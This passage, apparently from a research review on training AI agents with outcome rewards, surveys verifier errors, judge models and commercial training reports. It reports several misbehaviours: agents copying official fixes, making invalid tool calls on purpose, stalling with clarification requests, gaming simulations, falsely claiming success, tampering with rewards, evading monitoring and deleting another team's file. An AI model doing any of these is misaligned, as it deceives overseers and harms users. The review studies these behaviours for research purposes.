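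Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had labeled corrupt and confirmed about 94% of them. They couldn't find violations the judge had missed this way. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts, so its lower rate may partly reflect leniency. The definition counts a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden refund, so the 78% is not a rate of serious harm.

A coding agent can reach a working fix through a poor process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by comparing each with other passing attempts at the same task and checking whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. It classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress or never tested its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. It also depends on the score cutoff,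 and an unusual but good approach may score badly.

Agents can also find the answer instead of working it out. On SWE-bench Pro, some agents copied the official fix from the project's version history. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the share of tasks with at least one deliberate violation of this kind, using only tasks that all the models passed. The share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% (GPT-5.1) to 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol), then fell to 0% (GPT-6 Astra). Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drops to better alignment, because access to the version history and the internet may have differed between runs.

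### Tests that accept wrong work and reject right work

A verifier can be wrong even when the agent doesn't try to fool it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them checked results. In τ-bench's airline tasks, 38% of requests are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than a GPT-4o agent's 35%. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape. OSWorld scored a leading agent too low because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered the agent's score on the browser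 tasks by 28 points.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran fixes by the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the fixes that had passed, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But stricter tests can also be wrong. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details peculiar to the official fix. They corrected or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but some of the 2,184 rejected fixes may still be valid.

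The most thorough audit, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,001 training tasks from SWE-Gym. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined every check that the original code fails and a correct fix must pass. If either model suspected that a check would reject a correct fix, agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the task description and ran the tests on them. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected an alternative that the models considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the tasks had a faulty check. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks themselves and agreed that 33 required something the agent couldn't have known.

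Faulty tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the number of successes from zero to seven out of eight.

When every attempt in a group fails, the cause may be faulty tests rather than a hard task. Reflection makes this problem worse, because a model that has to explain why a correct fix failed is looking for a mistake that doesn't exist.

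False successes were spread more evenly. Zhang and colleagues ran code that confirmed faults in 26.1% of the 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests on audited tasks. Another 37.3% remained undecided, so the true share of wrong fixes could be higher.

### Models as judges

Models that judge trajectories make mistakes too. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories from web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the attempts each one judged successful were failures. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, recognised 83% of the real successes.

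The benchmarks' own rules made the opposite mistake, recognising only 56% of the real successes. Of the runs they marked as successful, 84% were. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to experts, 25.6% by the rules and 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge.

The judges often accepted the agent's account of its own work. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent stopped with cereal still in the shopping cart, and the judge described this as a purchase.

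Rosset and colleagues designed their judge, the Universal Verifier, to avoid such errors. It writes a checklist from the task before it sees the attempt, selects the most relevant screenshots for each item, and gives the screenshots priority over the agent's claims. It accepted 1% of failed attempts in one set of human-labelled trajectories and 8% in another, compared with 22% and 40% for an earlier judge, WebJudge. But it also rejected almost a third of the real successes in both sets. For another older judge, WebVoyager's, switching to a stronger model cut the share of failed attempts it accepted from 45% to 10% in the first set but raised the share of real successes it rejected from 24% to 44%.

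People disagree about these labels too. The Universal Verifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines.

Where one is available, a program that reads the application's state is usually a more accurate judge than a model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched it on 95. The executable checks in *SCALECUA* (2026) agreed with experts less often, on 82.5% of 160 trajectories.

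### When true successes are rare

Even with error rates that sound tolerable, a judge can fill a collection of "successful" trajectories mostly with failures. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 50. At its error rates from the first set, WebJudge would accept 67% of the 50 successes, or about 34, and 22% of the 950 failures, or 209. Only 14% of the 243 accepted attempts would be real successes.

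In general, if p is the true success rate, s the share of successes the judge accepts and f the share of failures it accepts, then

share of accepted attempts that are real successes = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

| True success rate | WebJudge (f = 22%) | Universal Verifier, first set (f = 1%) | Universal Verifier, second set (f = 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 14% | 78% | 31% |
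| 1% | 3% | 41% | 8% |

When successes are rare, the rate of false successes matters much more than the rate of false failures. The false-success rate is also hard to measure precisely. The first set had only 140 trajectories, so a rate of 1% means at most one or two mistakes.

GRPO has a similar problem with hard tasks. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, a judge that accepts 22% of failures will accept at least one of them 86% of the time. Correct labels would give all eight rollouts an advantage of zero, but if the judge accepts exactly one failure, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

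### Finding the step that caused a failure

A reflection also depends on working out why an attempt failed. Researchers can test part of this ability by giving a model the record of a failed episode and asking which step was to blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) did this with records from teams of agents and introduced the benchmark Who&When. *HPFA* (2026) treats that benchmark as the start of research on automated failure attribution. Annotators mark the earliest step whose error led to the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. *Step accuracy* is how often the model picks that step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it picks a step by the right agent.

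Step accuracy is still low. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on AgentErrata, another set of annotated failures. When simply asked, the models found the right step in 2–4% of cases and named the right type of error in 18–21%. With AgentScope, a system that checks competing explanations against the whole record and tries to separate causes from their later effects, those figures rose to 28–31% and 42–46%.

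These figures cast doubt on methods such as R³L, which restarts an episode from the step that the model identifies as the mistake. They matter less for ordinary reflections, because naming an adjacent step counts as an error even though it might lead to the same advice. A reflection can also help by passing on facts, such as the location of the desk lamp.

Which step caused a failure can also be debatable. In an example in *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. The annotators blame step 16. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that such annotations are often ambiguous. *DeFA*'s method has a model judge whether each suspect step had a correct alternative and whether taking it would have rescued the attempt. The model works only from the record,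 and the episode is not rerun to check its answer.

Better questions alone may not solve the problem. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity while processing failed trajectories only weakly distinguished the steps responsible for the failure from the others. The researchers had to train a separate network to bring out the difference.

### Predicting the outcome before the end

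In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) studied the easier problem of whether, and how early, successful and failed attempts at the same task look different. They collected 50 rollouts per task from each of three models and kept the tasks with both successes and failures. A text encoder turned every action and reply into an embedding. They left out the agent's reasoning, which added nothing useful in a test with one model.

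A small network called Precog-RM then condenses each trajectory into a single point. Its training pulls successes at the same task together and pushes failures away from them. For a new task, it needs a few labelled rollouts, from which it calculates an average success and an average failure. If a new trajectory lies at distance d₁ from the average success and d₀ from the average failure, then

predicted probability of success = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

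A trajectory at distance 1 from the average success and 3 from the average failure gets a probability of 88%.

Gill and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For complete trajectories, Precog-RM reached 0.93–0.95 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 0.87–0.92 on a test of function calls. It reached only 0.78–0.87 on AgentClinic, where the agent plays a doctor, even after Gill and colleagues removed many cases that the agent could solve without ordering tests. A model that diagnoses from its own medical knowledge leaves few signs of this in its actions.

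Another version made predictions during the episode and stopped it once its predicted probability of success or failure reached 90%. It stopped 45% of the τ²-bench rollouts early and predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of those. On the function-call test, it stopped 37% early and was correct in 90% of those. On AgentClinic, its early predictions were close to chance. In some environments, then, the record contains signs of success or failure well before the episode ends.

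This doesn't mean the network can find the mistake. In one test, a version that received the order of the steps did worse than one that didn't, and shuffling the steps barely changed its score. Precog-RM seems to rely on which actions and replies occur rather than on their order. On benchmarks outside its training, it did no better than an untrained network. Its labels also come from each benchmark's checker, so it learns to predict the checker's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

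### From counting errors to measuring harm

Annotation studies count wrong labels, but they can't show how much a given error harms learning. That depends partly on whether the errors are random. If a judge accepts successes with probability s and failures with probability f, whatever else the agent did, the expected reward after an action is

f + (s − f) × chance of success

Random errors mostly slow learning down, because actions keep their correct order as long as s is greater than f, but the differences between them shrink. Suppose the agent succeeds 5% of the time on average and 10% of the time after a certain action. Imitating the true successes would double that action's probability. With WebJudge's error rates, imitating the accepted attempts would raise it by only 9%.

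Systematic errors in the outcome label can reinforce the wrong behaviour. If a judge labels a task successful because the agent claims success, training makes such claims more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which systematic false failure labels mainly delayed learning, while systematic false success labels could stall it or make it collapse.

To measure the harm, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, three times each. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Replacing only the never-solved tasks, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. Faulty tests were most common in those tasks, but their groups of attempts almost always scored all zeros, which has no effect on training under GRPO. The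 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did more damage, because they made up a fifth of the groups that did affect training.

The same study added tests that caught about a quarter of the false successes, and this made no detectable difference to the trained model. False successes may still be harmful, since the tests missed about three quarters of them.

Gill and colleagues also provide some evidence about wrong labels. During GRPO training, they used Precog-RM to stop rollouts early and gave each one its predicted outcome as the reward. With true outcomes, Qwen3-8B rose from 20.8% to 35.0% on τ²-bench's shop tasks. With the most cautious predictions, it reached 35.6% and used 10% less computation. With the most aggressive setting, it used 63% less but reached only 28.3%, about half the gain. Wrong predictions probably explain much of that loss, but the stopped rollouts were also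 shorter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

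## Reports from agents trained on outcomes in commercial use

Companies that sell agents also train them on outcomes, using far more tasks than most research groups can afford and sometimes having customers judge success. But these companies choose what to publish, and they usually change several things at once without training a second model for comparison. Their reports can show that a method works at scale, but they seldom show how much of a product's improvement came from it.

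### Tasks with a known answer

In June 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. According to the company's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the agent takes 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses in an average task. Moonshot trained it on whether its final answer was correct, using an automated system that wrote questions with reference answers and removed those that were ambiguous, wrong or too easy.

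Moonshot's training, like GiGPO, discounts the reward for each step of a correct attempt according to how many steps follow it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first step of a correct search would earn 0.63 if the search took 10 steps and 0.32 if it took 23. Training therefore favours short searches, although some questions need long ones.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many fields, the agent's score rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, a record at the time. Moonshot attributes almost all of the gain to training on outcomes. But the program around the model also matters, because it lets the agent discard documents it no longer needs, so an attempt can run for more than 50 cycles instead of about 10. In an early test, a model trained with this feature ran for 30% more cycles and scored higher. Moonshot would have to train a second model in the same program by another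 method, such as imitation, to find out how much of the 18-point gain came from learning from outcomes.

Much commercial work has no reference answer. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's announcement of another model, describes using a model to judge such work and continually retraining that judge on tasks that a program can check. The retraining helps only if the judge's skill on those tasks carries over to work that a program can't check.

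### One attempt per task

The Chinese company Z.ai trains its GLM models on a similar mixture of checkable tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) lists more than 10,000 real software tasks, along with command-line tasks and difficult web searches. Attempts at such tasks vary greatly in length, which is a problem for GRPO because it can't compute advantages until the slowest attempt in a group finishes. By then, other updates may have changed the model.

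Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train on only one attempt per task, as soon as it ends. A second network, like PPO's critic, predicts the result and provides the baseline that GRPO would take from a group of attempts. They update this network twice for every update to the agent, because poor predictions lead to poor updates. They also ignore any token whose probability has changed too much since the agent wrote it. In the software experiment, the limits were one fifth and four times the original probability.

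Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 27.0% after GRPO with the same token limits, and 29.8% after the new method. The difference of 2.8 points (14 problems) between GRPO and the new method could be due to chance, since its standard error is almost three points if we treat the two results as independent. On a mathematics competition, the scores were 93.5% and 97.3%.

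Both methods used 128 attempts per update, but GRPO's attempts covered 16 tasks and the new method's covered 128. The greater variety of tasks may explain some of the gain.

CANOPY's agent did much better with groups of 32 than with groups of eight, but the second network makes it possible to learn from single attempts. When Hou and colleagues replaced that network with the average of the last eight rewards for each task, the competition score fell to 79.8%.

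Z.ai has used the method to train GLM-5.2, which is 25 times as large as the model in these experiments. Hou and colleagues report no comparison for GLM-5.2, so the evidence that the method is better comes from the smaller model.

A method that needs only one attempt also suits training on real users, who will not repeat a request eight times from the same starting point. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which a judge model took the place of real users. It gave a reward of 1 only if a text was good and in the favoured style, which changed from cute to melodramatic and then to classical. The model being trained adapted to each change faster than a version whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards.

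### Users as the verifier

The company Cursor sells a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each episode is a single suggestion, so there is no credit to divide among steps.

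In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and any further suggestions that follow it. Cursor designed the reward so that showing nothing is the best choice when Tab can't predict what the programmer will do.

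The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would show 79 and programmers would still accept about 30. They would reject 49 instead of 70, which is a benefit, but it doesn't show that Tab became better at predicting edits.

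A simpler approach would be to train a separate model to hide suggestions that programmers will probably reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain considered this but preferred to change Tab itself. They don't report testing such a filter, so it might have led to a similar improvement.

Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs its own benchmarks to check that the new version is no worse, and releases it.

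In this cycle, the outcome for Composer is a user's response, which usually takes up to an hour to arrive, whereas test results are available as soon as the tests have run. Cursor expects the wait to grow to several hours as agents take on longer tasks, but it also expects the responses to be clearer because users will be judging finished work.

The outcome of an edit can also depend on the user. A programmer who wants a quick fix may keep an edit that a colleague would undo as untidy. Cursor hopes to use such differences to adapt Composer to particular organisations. When one model is trained for everyone, however, these differences add noise, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training needs large batches to make progress.

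Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method for Tab that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press the Tab key within 10 seconds. A suggestion that the user reads carefully and accepts after 12 seconds is therefore recorded as rejected.

Cursor ran an *A/B test* of Composer, giving different users different versions at the same time and comparing the results. Such controlled comparisons are unusual among these reports. With the improved version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster.

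These gains are small. If 80% of edits had survived before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%. Cursor gives no margins of error or user counts. The measures also resemble the user responses that Composer was being trained to improve, so they don't show whether its code was more often correct, since a user may keep an edit without noticing a bug in it.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The coding agents in the previous section did this when they copied the official fix from a project's version history. Loopholes in Composer's reward led to two more examples during its training.

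Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, since a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor solved this by counting invalid calls as failures. CANOPY's quarantine, which removes episodes that end in a server crash, could create the same incentive if an agent found a way to cause crashes that looked like the server's fault.

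In the second loophole, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some requests do need clarification, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and its rate of editing began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. A reward of 0 for doing nothing had been useful in Tab, but a user who asks Composer for a change expects it to make one.

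Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to hide, because people who need working code will object to a trick that would pass a benchmark. This is plausible for obvious failures, but users won't object to faults they can't see, and Cursor credits its monitoring with discovering the second case. Cursor published only two examples, both of which it had fixed, so we can infer little from them about how often Composer finds loopholes.

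In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that Composer can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that would earn more reward in the simulation. Cursor therefore tries to make its simulations closely resemble users' computers.

### Whether the habit spreads

A loophole in one task matters more if the agent learns a general habit of trying to satisfy the verifier. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during training on outcomes. They call the habit *reward-seeking* and distinguish it from reward hacking, because a model can hack a reward by learning one trick without considering what the verifier rewards.

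They made two copies of each saved version and trained them on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that automatic graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = share of compact loops in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy used compact loops 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If reading about compact loops simply made a model more likely to use them, both copies should change by a similar amount and the gap should stay near zero.

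The gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. In similar tests that set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap stayed small. Comparing these versions gives better evidence than a single comparison of finished products, because the versions came from one training run. But that run focused on capabilities and left out safety training, so the results don't show how strong the tendency was in the model that OpenAI released.

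In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately allowed reward hacking to see what else a model would learn from it. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's commercial Opus models on 80 of the company's training environments, all of which they knew an agent could exploit. They consider this a plausible substitute for a commercial training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating.

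The model learned to exploit the environments. In separate simulated tests, it also broke into systems without permission, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. When a test had no clear grader, the trained model behaved well, so the problem is hard to detect with ordinary safety tests. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking rewards beyond the current episode.

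The comparison with the earlier version shows that the training changed the model's behaviour, but the training provided both a lot of practice and the opportunity to cheat. Training the same starting model in repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effects of the two.

Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend searching environments for loopholes before training and monitoring agents during it. Since some cheating will probably escape both checks, they also recommend *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable there, so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit.

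### Cheating rates in released models

Finished products still differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

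Small differences between models may not mean much. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also do not establish that training on outcomes caused the behaviour, because the models differ in size, data and safety training.

An agent's surroundings can also change how often it cheats, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before there were any submissions to see. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

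Marking the cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. If a lesson memory stores failures as well as successes, an agent may likewise copy a trick from a stored trajectory even when the trick is labeled as failed.
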